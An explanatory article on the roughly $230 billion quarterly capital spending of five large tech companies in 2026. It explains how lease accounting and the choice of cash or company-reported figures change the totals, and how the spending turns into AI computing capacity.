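# Big Tech's capital spending of $230 billion a quarter: what it buys, how it is paid for and whether it will last

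## What the $230.4 billion figure says

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle run some of the largest data centers in the world, buildings full of computers that store data, serve websites and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In the latest quarter that each had reported by November 2026, the five companies together paid $230.4 billion for property and equipment, or about $2.5 billion a day. That was up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, and it was $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses generated over the same three months.

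Investors disagree about how long this spending can continue. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big AI cloud company to announce a cut within six months. The companies still planned to spend more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of five tech giants at up to $828 billion.

### Who counted, and what

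The total comes from *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, a November 2026 brief from the research arm of PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and commerce. Its analysts added up what the five companies had paid for property and equipment, using the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

The five companies' quarters do not cover exactly the same months. Oracle's financial year starts in June, so its quarter ran from June through August, while the other four reported on July through September. Company labels also differ. Microsoft calls July to September 2026 the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027, while Amazon (2026) calls the same months the third quarter of 2026. The one-month offset matters little because the result holds without Oracle. By PYMNTS's count, the other four spent $201.9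 billion and generated $175.5 billion.

The industry calls companies that run data centers on the largest scale *hyperscalers*. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Oracle rent much of their computing power to other businesses, which is what "the cloud" means in practice. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds mainly for its own services. Some counts of the hyperscalers leave Oracle out.

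### Cash in and cash out

*Capital spending*, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as servers, buildings and cooling plants. It excludes wages and electricity bills, because the company uses up the labor and power more or less at once. The $230.4 billion is *cash* capital spending, the amount the companies actually paid for property and equipment during the quarter. Other published totals for the same companies and months differ, mostly because they treat leases and unpaid bills differently.

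*Operating cash flow* is the cash that a company's business brings in during a period, before it pays for property and equipment. Customers' payments flow in; suppliers, staff and tax offices take their part. For the five companies together it was $198.6 billion. Take capital spending away from that and what remains is *free cash flow*, the money a company could hand to shareholders, use to repay debt or keep:

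free cash flow = operating cash flow − cash capital spending

$198.6 billion − $230.4 billion = −$31.8 billion

A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative. Alphabet earned a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter but had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, because its capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The two measures differ because free cash flow subtracts the whole price of a server in the quarter when the company pays for it, whereas profit subtracts that price gradually over the years the server is in use. A shortfall does not by itself show that a company is in trouble, as PYMNTS notes about its own figures. The company covers the shortfall by drawing on its reserves or raising money from investors, and a rich company may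 do either by choice.

Operating cash flow also depends on what is counted. Oracle's $23.1 billion includes $11.4 billion that customers paid in advance for services it has yet to deliver. Oracle's accounts treat those payments as having a significant financing component, meaning that they work partly like a loan from the customer. Without them, Oracle's operating cash flow would be about $11.7 billion, and the five companies' shortfall would grow from $31.8 billion to $43.2 billion.

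### The same quarter a year earlier

In the comparable quarter of 2025 the five companies spent $105.8 billion and had $61.4 billion left over, so their operations must have brought in about $167.2 billion. By the latest quarter, capital spending had risen by about 118% and operating cash flow by about 19%.

The shortfall came from higher capital spending, not a weakening business. The five companies' operating cash flow was $31.4 billion higher than a year earlier, but their capital spending was $124.6 billion higher. The $93.2 billion difference turned a surplus of $61.4 billion into a deficit of $31.8 billion. Spending on property and equipment rose from 63 cents to $1.16 for each dollar of operating cash flow. If capital spending had grown only as fast as operating cash flow, it would have been about $126 billion, and the surplus would have grown.

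### Company by company

The five companies spent different amounts. The table gives each company's cash capital spending and free cash flow in billions of dollars, with "about" marking figures that were calculated.

| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Cash capital spending | A year earlier | Change | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July–September | about 77 | about 35 | about +120% | worse than −15 |
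| Alphabet | July–September | 51.4 | about 24 | +114% | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | July–September | 39.4 | about 19 | about +105% | positive |
| Meta | July–September | about 34 | about 19 | about +80% | −2.1 |
| Oracle | June–August | 28.5 | 8.5 | +235% | −5.4 |
| All five | | 230.4 | 105.8 | +118% | −31.8 |

Microsoft's $39.4 billion is the cash payment that PYMNTS took from the company's cash flow statement. Oracle's latest spending and free cash flow are from its SEC filing, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Its year-earlier spending is from CNBC, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's and Meta's growth rates are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard of four hyperscalers that doesn't include Oracle.

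Amazon's and Meta's spending is harder to work out because the headline numbers for both include some payments on finance leases, long leases that accounting treats much like purchases. Subtracting Microsoft and Alphabet from the four-company total of $201.9 billion leaves $111.1 billion for the other two. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts Meta at $34.9 billion including lease principal, so Amazon paid at least about $76 billion. It paid at most $78.7 billion, which is Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon with finance leases. For Amazon's year-earlier quarter, CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* gives $34.2 billion, and Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $36 billion. Microsoft's year-earlier figure is the total minus the figures for the other four companies.

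Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together account for at most $16.6 billion of the five companies' combined $31.8 billion shortfall, so Amazon's deficit for the quarter must be at least $15 billion, plus any surplus Microsoft had. Amazon also spent the most and increased its spending the most, accounting for about a third of the five companies' total increase.

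Oracle is the smallest of the five spenders, but it spent the most relative to its revenue. Its capital spending more than tripled to $28.5 billion, nearly one and a half times its quarterly revenue of $19.35 billion. Meta spent a little over half of its revenue, Microsoft about 43%, and Amazon, which has a vast retail business with thin margins, about 38%. The combined total obscures these differences, and a sum that Amazon or Microsoft could absorb for some time would be harder for Oracle to absorb.

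A second count supports the size of the swing. Fitzgerald put the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta over the previous twelve months at $62.4 billion, down $88.2 billion from $150.6 billion one quarter before. The change in a twelve-month total is the difference between the quarter added and the quarter dropped. In PYMNTS's figures, excluding Oracle, the quarter added had a deficit of $26.4 billion and the quarter dropped had a surplus of about $61.8 billion, which gives the same fall. An arithmetic error in either count now looks unlikely, but the match doesn't verify the companies' own accounts, because both counts are based on them.

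### Not all of it is for AI

The $230.4 billion covers all property and equipment, whatever its purpose. Amazon's spending best shows how broad that category is. In *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release*, chief executive Andy Jassy named chips, robotics and low earth orbit satellites alongside AI as reasons to invest in 2026. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that this year's $220 billion budget includes robots and satellites. According to Fitzgerald, the cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capital spending in the quarter, which leaves over a third for everything else Amazon does. Even AWS sells plenty of ordinary storage and computing unrelated to AI.

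The case for calling this an AI boom rests more on the growth in spending than on its level. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion, which Amazon says "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". Oracle attributes its increase to the expansion of its data centers, and Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. None of these statements includes a dollar figure for AI alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing for AI, considers them enough to support the general claim that AI drives the growth, but notes that the exact portion is not available.

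A rough lower bound on AI's share is still possible. If none of the $105.8 billion spent a year earlier was for AI, and spending on everything else has stayed level since, AI accounts for the $124.6 billion increase, or 54% of the latest total. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because much of the 2025 spending was already for AI. The weak point is the assumption that other spending stayed level, since Amazon's satellites and robots may well have cost more this year than last.

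### Growth since 2023

The rise began well before the past year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $1.1 trillion between the start of the AI boom in 2023 and the end of June 2026, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese site 观点网. In the following quarter they spent $210 billion, including finance leases, by Fitzgerald's count. That one quarter, out of fifteen, accounts for about a sixth of their spending since the boom began and equals 84% of their spending in all of 2024.

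Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined capital spending grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, spending doubles about every fifteen months (ln 2 / ln 1.72 ≈ 1.28 years). For each quarter, its researchers used SEC filings to add up the cash the companies paid for property and equipment and the value of assets they acquired under new finance leases. They then fitted an exponential curve to the quarterly totals by fitting a straight line to their logarithms.

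Growth of 118% in the latest year would mean doubling in under eleven months, a sharp acceleration, but part of it comes from the choice of measure. PYMNTS counts only cash, and on that basis spending by the four companies other than Oracle rose by about 107%. Fitzgerald, who includes finance leases, puts the increase for the same four at 84%. The items left out of the cash count fell from about $17 billion a year ago to about $8 billion now, so excluding them makes growth look faster. Adding Oracle's cash spending to Fitzgerald's totals gives growth of about 95% for all five companies. This is the fairest comparison with Epoch AI's 72%, though the two still treat some leases differently. Spending growth has therefore sped up, but by roughly half as much as it has on the cash measure.

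## How capital spending is counted

Microsoft has two figures for its capital spending between July and September 2026. It told investors that it had spent $45.2 billion, but its cash flow statement shows payments of $39.4 billion. Both figures are correct, and they differ in when they count a purchase and how they treat leases. Accounting rules determine what belongs in the cash flow statement, while each company decides what to call capital spending when it talks to investors. Anyone adding up the spending of several companies therefore has to choose one kind of figure or mix the two.

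### Cash, finance leases and operating leases

The simplest method is to count cash payments, and PYMNTS used this method for the $230.4 billion figure. Each payment counts in the quarter when the company makes it, even if the servers arrived months earlier.

A company can also rent a data center for many years. Accounting rules recognize two kinds of lease, and one of them, the *finance lease*, is so similar to a purchase that the tenant records it as one. Suppose a company leases a building this way for 15 years, and the payments it owes are worth $1 billion on the day the lease begins. It records a $1 billion building and a $1 billion debt, as if it had borrowed the money and bought the building, though it has paid hardly any cash. As the company pays off the debt over the following years, its cash flow statement groups the repayments with its other borrowing instead of its purchases of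 property and equipment, so the $1 billion never counts as cash capital spending.

Companies that count finance leases do so differently. Microsoft adds the whole $1 billion in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta, as Epoch AI notes, adds only the principal it repays, the part of each payment that reduces the debt. On this lease, that would average about $17 million a quarter. Alphabet and Oracle report only cash spending.

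An *operating lease* is closer to ordinary rent. Companies leave it out of capital spending and pay the rent out of operating cash flow. Microsoft (2026) listed higher operating lease payments among the reasons its operating cash flow was held back in the June quarter. Rent on an operating lease therefore lowers free cash flow, while repaying principal on a finance lease doesn't, even if the tenant occupies the same building and pays the same amount.

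The table shows what enters each count.

| What happens in the quarter | Cash only | Microsoft's own figure | Meta's own figure | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment arrives and the company pays for it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equipment arrives, but the bill is still unpaid | no | yes | no | no |
| The company pays for equipment that arrived earlier | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A finance lease begins | no | full value | no | full value |
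| The company repays principal on a finance lease | no | no | yes | no |
| The company pays rent on an operating lease | no | no | no | no |

A lease that a company has signed but that has not yet begun appears in none of these columns, however large it is.

### Microsoft's $45.2 billion

Microsoft's quarterly report lists $5.2 billion of assets obtained under finance leases. Adding that to the $39.4 billion spent in cash gives $44.6 billion, $0.6 billion less than the company's own total of $45.2 billion. PYMNTS warns that the figures don't reconcile by simple addition.

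The remaining difference is due to timing. Microsoft (2025) told investors a year earlier that its total differs from its cash payments mainly because of finance leases, and also because it receives some goods before it pays for them. If servers arrive in late September and Microsoft pays for them in October, its own measure counts them in the September quarter, but the cash payment falls in the December quarter. The September quarter's cash payments also include servers that arrived in June. These two effects rarely cancel out. A remainder of $0.6 billion would mean that slightly more equipment arrived than Microsoft paid for.

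It is not even certain whether that remainder is positive or negative. In *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood put the quarter's finance leases at $7.4 billion. That figure implies that Microsoft received $37.8 billion of purchased goods and paid $39.4 billion, which would include $1.6 billion for older bills. Neither source explains the $2.2 billion difference between the two lease figures. With either figure, payments roughly matched deliveries.

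In the September quarter of 2025, Microsoft's capital spending was well above its cash payments. The total was $34.9 billion, of which $19.4 billion was cash, $11.1 billion was finance leases and the other $4.4 billion was equipment that had arrived but that Microsoft had yet to pay for. Such unpaid bills rose from $6.9 billion to $22.6 billion in nine months (王, 2026, *微软，开始收租了*), so cash payments lagged deliveries by about $15.7 billion over that period. By the June quarter of 2026, payments no longer lagged. Microsoft reported $41 billion of capital spending, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash, slightly more than the value of the goods it received outside those leases.

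### Why growth looks faster in cash

Over the year to September 2026, Microsoft's capital spending rose 30% ($10.3 billion) by the company's own measure and 103% ($20 billion) measured by cash payments.

Two changes explain the $9.7 billion difference between those increases. New finance leases fell from $11.1 billion to $5.2 billion, which accounts for $5.9 billion. The other $3.8 billion arose because deliveries exceeded payments by $4.4 billion in the earlier quarter but by only $0.6 billion in the later one. (With Hood's lease figure, the split is $3.7 billion and $6 billion.) Microsoft gave the same two reasons, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Microsoft obtained almost half of its new capacity in 2025 in ways that the cash measure missed, but in 2026 it paid cash for most of its new capacity.

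Subtracting finance leases from Microsoft's own capital spending figure gives a closer estimate than either 30% or 103% of how much more equipment and construction it bought. This leaves the goods Microsoft bought outright, counted when they arrived. These rose from $23.8 billion to between $37.8 billion and $40 billion, or by 59% to 68%. Some of the increase came from higher prices, since Hood mentioned higher memory and storage costs.

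Finance leases also make capital spending uneven from quarter to quarter. Microsoft counts the full value of a lease on the day it begins, so one large site can raise a quarter's total, and a late handover can reduce it. The company had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the September quarter but fell short because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late.

### PYMNTS and Fitzgerald

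There are two main totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. PYMNTS counted $201.9 billion in cash, and Fitzgerald counted about $210 billion including finance leases. His figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, plus Microsoft's own $45.2 billion, add up to $210.2 billion. The table compares the two totals in billions of dollars. It groups Amazon with Meta because only the sum of PYMNTS's figures for them is known.

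| Company | Cash | With finance leases | Gap | Gap a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 39.4 | 45.2 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 51.4 | 0 | about 0 |
| Amazon and Meta | 111.1 | 113.6 | 2.5 | about 1.5 |
| All four | 201.9 | 210.2 | 8.3 | about 17 |

Microsoft accounts for most of the gap between the two counts in 2026 and accounted for nearly all of it in 2025. That is why spending grew 107% in cash but 84% in Fitzgerald's figures. Spending by the other three companies grew about 109% in cash and about 108% with finance leases.

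Fitzgerald's total also combines different measures of spending. It includes the full value of Microsoft's leases, Microsoft's unpaid bills, Meta's lease repayments and Alphabet's cash spending. This makes little difference this quarter, because outside Microsoft the leases are small compared with cash spending. It would matter more if Meta, for example, began signing finance leases on Microsoft's scale, because its reported spending would include them only as it repaid them over many years.

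### The $828 billion for 2026

Annual totals also differ in which companies they cover. Quiroz-Gutierrez leaves out Oracle and reaches $828 billion for 2026 by adding the highest figure in each of five companies' forecasts: Amazon's $220 billion, Alphabet's $205 billion, Microsoft's roughly $170 billion, Meta's $145 billion and the $88 billion of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

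Without SpaceX, the sum is $740 billion, which matches the top of Fitzgerald's $720–740 billion range for the other four companies. In July the top of that range was $745 billion, so older articles may give that figure.

Quiroz-Gutierrez and PYMNTS each cover five companies, four of them the same, but Quiroz-Gutierrez includes SpaceX where PYMNTS includes Oracle. Both report that four of their five companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, with Microsoft the exception. The $230.4 billion quarterly total and the $828 billion annual total cover different groups, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless fraction.

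The annual figures also use different measures. Amazon's $220 billion is a forecast of cash spending, and Microsoft's $170 billion includes finance leases at full value.

### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI tries to avoid the companies' varying definitions by not using their headline figures. American companies file their accounts with the SEC in a machine-readable form, with a standard label on each number. Epoch AI uses these labels to find cash payments and new finance leases, then adds the two together. It doesn't count any spending twice, because repayments on earlier finance leases have a different label.

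For Microsoft's September quarter, the method gives the $44.6 billion calculated above, using the lease figure from the company's filing. Microsoft's own figure is $45.2 billion. The $0.6 billion difference is equipment that had arrived but that Microsoft hadn't paid for.

The companies don't all use the same labels in their filings. Amazon reports its purchases under a slightly different heading from the rest. Meta doesn't label new finance leases directly, so the researchers infer them from the change in its total stock of leased assets. For Oracle, they start from the value of the leased assets and add back the amount written off. Alphabet's finance leases were too small to matter before 2024, and it didn't use the lease label until then. When a filing gives only a running total for the year, the researchers subtract the earlier quarters. They assign each Oracle quarter to the calendar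 quarter it overlaps most, so September to November 2025 counts as the last quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI warns that the workarounds may miss some new finance leases, which would mainly affect its figures for Meta and Oracle. It also leaves out operating leases, partly because few others count them and partly because the companies disclose less about them. This second omission became more serious in July 2026, when Microsoft changed an assumption about its buildings. Epoch AI's totals therefore understate what the companies put into computing capacity.

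### Microsoft's longer-lived buildings

On July 29, 2026, Hood told investors that Microsoft was lengthening the assumed life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, starting with the financial year that began that month. She said the new figure reflected the company's operating history and how long it expected to use the buildings. The change spreads each building's cost over more years. Hood expected this to add very little to operating income in the first year, but the change had a larger effect on capital spending.

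The rules on leases link the two. A lease counts as a finance lease if it meets any one of several tests. One test is whether it covers the major part of the property's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. If a new data center will last 15 years, a 15-year lease covers all of its life and is a finance lease. If the building will last 25 years, the same lease covers 60% of its life and counts as rent, unless it meets another test, such as having payments that add up to nearly the whole value of the building. Under the 75% rule, extending a new building's life from 15 to 25 years raises the shortest lease that meets this test from a little over 11 years to almost 19.

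Because Microsoft counts finance leases in capital spending and leaves operating leases out, its forecast for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hood said that the company's spending plans were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft would occupy the same buildings and owe the same landlords the same money, and $15 billion of it would no longer be capital spending. (The later cut to $170 billion, in October, was for late deliveries.)

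Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told clients that the change was not controversial, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. A life of 25 years is normal for the industry, and Alphabet assumes anything from seven to 40 years for its data centers. Still, the timing was fortunate for Microsoft. A week earlier Alphabet's shares had fallen about 7% after it raised its own forecast, whereas Microsoft's rose 15.5% on the day after the call, the largest one-day gain in market value on record. The lease rules were probably not the reason for that gain, because on the same call Microsoft reported faster growth in its cloud business than it had forecast. Microsoft explained the change openly, but anyone who saw only its two forecasts would have taken it for a cut in spending.

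The change also distorts comparisons with the past. It applies only from July, so the whole $15 billion falls in the second half of 2026. If half of it belonged to the September quarter, Microsoft's capital spending on the old basis would have been nearly $53 billion, and its growth about 51% instead of 30%. Fitzgerald's growth figure for the four companies would rise from 84% to about 91%. The even split is a guess, and the late deliveries make it less reliable. Even so, the new treatment of leases explains only part of the slower growth in Microsoft's own figure, because finance leases had already halved by the June quarter, before the change took effect.

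The change does not affect cash capital spending, which never included finance leases. It will, however, somewhat reduce Microsoft's free cash flow in the years ahead, because the company will now pay the full rent on leases that would previously have been finance leases out of operating cash flow.

### Which figure for which question

Comparing cash capital spending with operating cash flow shows whether the companies can pay for the spending out of their own business. A separate Epoch AI analysis does this, excluding finance leases because they commit a company to future payments but take little cash at signing. Using data up to early 2026, it estimated that the five companies' operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and their cash capital spending about 70%, which would bring the two level around the third quarter of 2026. Spending did pass operating cash flow in that quarter.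 The trends for individual companies were less accurate. They had spending passing operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but it did so at both companies in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's result was partly due to a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own AI chips for sale, which count as inventory and so reduce operating cash flow instead of adding to capital spending.

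The choice of measure hardly affects growth rates over several years. Epoch AI's estimate of 70% a year for cash is almost the same as its 72% for cash plus finance leases, although the two estimates end one quarter apart. This is because payments eventually catch up with deliveries, and quarters with many new leases alternate with quarters with few. Over a single year, these timing differences can have a large effect. At Microsoft, they produced growth of 30% by one measure and 103% by another, so a one-year growth rate needs to be given with its measure.

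The company's own figure is the one to use when checking whether it is keeping to its plans, because its forecasts use the same definition. Microsoft's $39.4 billion of cash spending is a poor guide to whether it met a forecast of more than $50 billion that included leases. The comparison also requires the definition to stay the same between the forecast and the result, but in July it changed.

New computing capacity is the hardest thing to estimate from these numbers. Cash spending plus new finance leases comes closest, since a rented data center can run as many chips as an owned one. But this measure leaves out everything on operating leases, which since July 2026 has included more of Microsoft's new data centers.

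## What the money buys

The five companies rarely say how many chips they buy or how much computing power they add. Microsoft and Alphabet disclose a rough split between equipment and buildings. Outside researchers estimate the rest, mainly from chip makers' sales.

### From chips to cooling plants

AI data centers run on chips that do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Most of them are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for video games. Google designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. Each chip sits on a module with very fast memory. A server holds several modules, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), more memory and storage drives. Networking equipment links thousands of servers so that they can work on one task. The building brings in electricity and carries away the heat.

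Alphabet uses the term *technical infrastructure* for its TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs, networking equipment and its data centers, most of which it builds itself.

AI chips probably take about a third of the five companies' capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that buyers worldwide spent about $51 billion on AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, and that the five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. If they bought the same share of that quarter's chips, they spent about $36 billion, or 34% of their $105.8 billion in capital spending. Their actual share of chip spending could be higher or lower than 71%. Their share of computing power had been rising, so they probably bought a larger share of new chips, but Google and Amazon pay less for their own chips than others pay Nvidia. The other two-thirds of capital spending covers everything else in the chain,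 plus Amazon's warehouses, robots and satellites.

According to the same Epoch AI page, the data center that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle has a capital cost of $35 billion. The latest quarter's $230.4 billion would pay for six or seven data centers at that cost.

### The shift toward equipment

In the latest quarter, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and data centers made up the other 35%, according to the earnings call quoted by Fitzgerald. Alphabet's total capital spending was $51.4 billion, so at most about $33 billion went on equipment and $18 billion on data centers. The data center figure probably includes cooling and electrical equipment as well as buildings, since some of the assets it covers have useful lives as short as seven years.

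Microsoft divides its capital spending between short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and long-lived ones such as buildings. The short-lived share was roughly half in the September quarter of 2025, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* put it at two-thirds by the March quarter of 2026, and 陆涵之 (2026), reporting on the company's earnings call in *微软最新财报出炉*, put it at about three-quarters in the following September quarter.

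The latest rise in the short-lived share may be mostly due to accounting, because the July 2026 lease change removed some buildings from long-lived capital spending. Adding back $7.5 billion, half of the change's $15 billion effect on 2026, lowers the short-lived share to about 64%. The table shows the effect in billions of dollars.

| Microsoft's September quarter | Total | Short-lived | Long-lived | Short-lived share |
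|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34.9 | about 17 | about 17 | about 50% |
| 2026, as reported | 45.2 | about 34 | about 11 | about 75% |
| 2026, with leases treated as before | about 53 | about 34 | about 19 | about 64% |

The even split is still a guess, but the adjusted share is close to the March quarter's two-thirds and Alphabet's 65%. Late deliveries of leased buildings would also have reduced the long-lived part.

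Microsoft's balance sheet suggests that the rise from half to about two-thirds is real. Epoch AI found that the original cost of the company's physical assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, after subtracting about $13 billion of assets that Microsoft retired. Computers and networking equipment made up 57% of that growth and buildings 39%. Most retired assets are servers, so equipment made up a larger share of what Microsoft acquired, about 64% if all $13 billion was computing equipment.

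Over the year to September 2026, Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled, however the leases are treated. Its spending on long-lived assets either fell by about a third or rose slightly, depending on that treatment. More of the money now goes on machines that can start work soon after they arrive, if a building with power is ready, but that need replacing much sooner than a building does. Some of the short-lived spending already goes on replacing old servers, which adds less computing power than the price suggests. The shift also makes total spending more sensitive to the prices of computer parts.

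### Dearer memory

In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that higher component prices accounted for roughly $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend in the calendar year. Hood singled out memory and storage components in October.

A server needs a certain amount of memory, whatever the memory costs. Suppose that memory makes up $20,000 of the price of a $100,000 server. If the price of memory doubles, the server costs $120,000 and does the same work. A company with $12 million to spend can then buy 100 servers instead of 120. If it still buys 120, its capital spending rises by 20% for the same computing power.

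Microsoft's planned purchases would have cost $165 billion without the higher component prices, which added about 15% to the bill. Buildings contain almost no memory chips, and if the whole increase fell on the two-thirds of the budget that went on short-lived equipment, that equipment cost about a quarter more as a result.

Higher prices also explain a good part of Microsoft's planned growth in spending. om.co puts the company's 2025 capital spending at about $118 billion, so the original plan for 2026 was an increase of 61%. If the $25 billion measures the change in prices since 2025, Microsoft was planning to buy about 40% more than it had that year. Cheaper parts played no role in Microsoft's later cuts to the plan.

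Meta also blamed component prices, along with extra data center costs, when it raised both ends of its 2026 forecast by $10 billion in April. It didn't say how much was due to each. If higher prices made up 13% of spending at all five companies, as they do in Microsoft's plan, they would account for about $30 billion of the latest quarter's $230.4 billion. That figure is very rough, because Amazon's warehouses need little memory and the companies may have signed supply contracts at different prices.

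### The computing power gained

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the Epoch AI study *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year, as the success of ChatGPT and the language model GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip.

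Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. Its *AI Chip Sales* database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

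The number of chips is the hardest part to estimate because chip makers don't consistently publish how many they sell. The researchers work from company revenue, chip prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. In most of their 90% confidence intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. They are most confident in their figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. They leave out some chips, including those Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

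The 2.5-fold growth is in the capacity added each quarter, not the total in use. It covers all buyers worldwide, but it should be a fair guide to the five companies' purchases because they hold most of the total capacity, and their share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The figure includes chips that have been delivered but not yet installed in a data center.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Juniewicz and You's figures may also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI notes that it had recorded no revenue from them by the end of July.

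More chips and better chips both add computing power. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in its second. The combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, because the average chip was also about 20% more powerful (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

### Why computing power outgrows spending

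The link between dollars and computing power is a simple product:

growth in computing power = growth in chip spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimated the second factor, performance per dollar, by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, it rose about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. New chips cost more than old ones, but performance has risen faster than price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs roughly 200 times as well.

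The table splits growth into the two factors, using Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Each entry is a multiple, so 2.5 means two and a half times as much. The small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Period | Chip spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
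| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

In 2023 nearly all the growth came from higher spending. Buyers' spending on AI chips quadrupled over the year, while performance per dollar stayed about the same. The hyperscalers' total capital spending grew much more slowly, so AI chips must have taken a much larger share of it. A company can shift its budget toward AI chips like this only once, which helps explain why the sixfold growth didn't last. In 2025 better chips contributed more than extra spending, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

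The last two rows show faster growth than Juniewicz and You's 2.5-fold trend. Those rows compare single quarters and stop at the end of 2025, whereas the trend uses every quarter since 2024 and continues into 2026.

Over several years, the estimates for spending and computing power fit together well. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' capital spending grew 72% a year. Performance per dollar grew 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. Together, these imply almost exactly 2.5-fold growth a year (1.72 × 1.45 ≈ 2.49). The close match is partly luck, because the estimates cover different periods and different groups of buyers.

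Older data show the same pattern. The cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Those rates imply about a third more performance per dollar each year.

The gain per dollar in 2026 was probably smaller than the chip figures suggest. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip and its module, so they miss any rise in the cost of a server's other memory and storage. They also stop at the end of 2025, before Microsoft gave its $25 billion estimate. And they understate what Google's and Amazon's chips would cost an outside buyer, because they use the price the two companies pay their manufacturers.

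### Capacity to run AI agents

Operations per second are only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip can do. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, such as finding and fixing a software bug. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). Both figures cover all chips sold to date, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales.

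The difference comes mainly from memory and the connections between chips. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and a running record of the conversation from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. An agent's record grows long because it includes every file the agent has opened and every step it has taken. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, long conversations take up so much of the fast memory next to the chip that some of the record has to move to ordinary memory or storage drives.

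A newer chip with more memory and faster connections can run many more agents than would be expected from its operations per second alone. Li used Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

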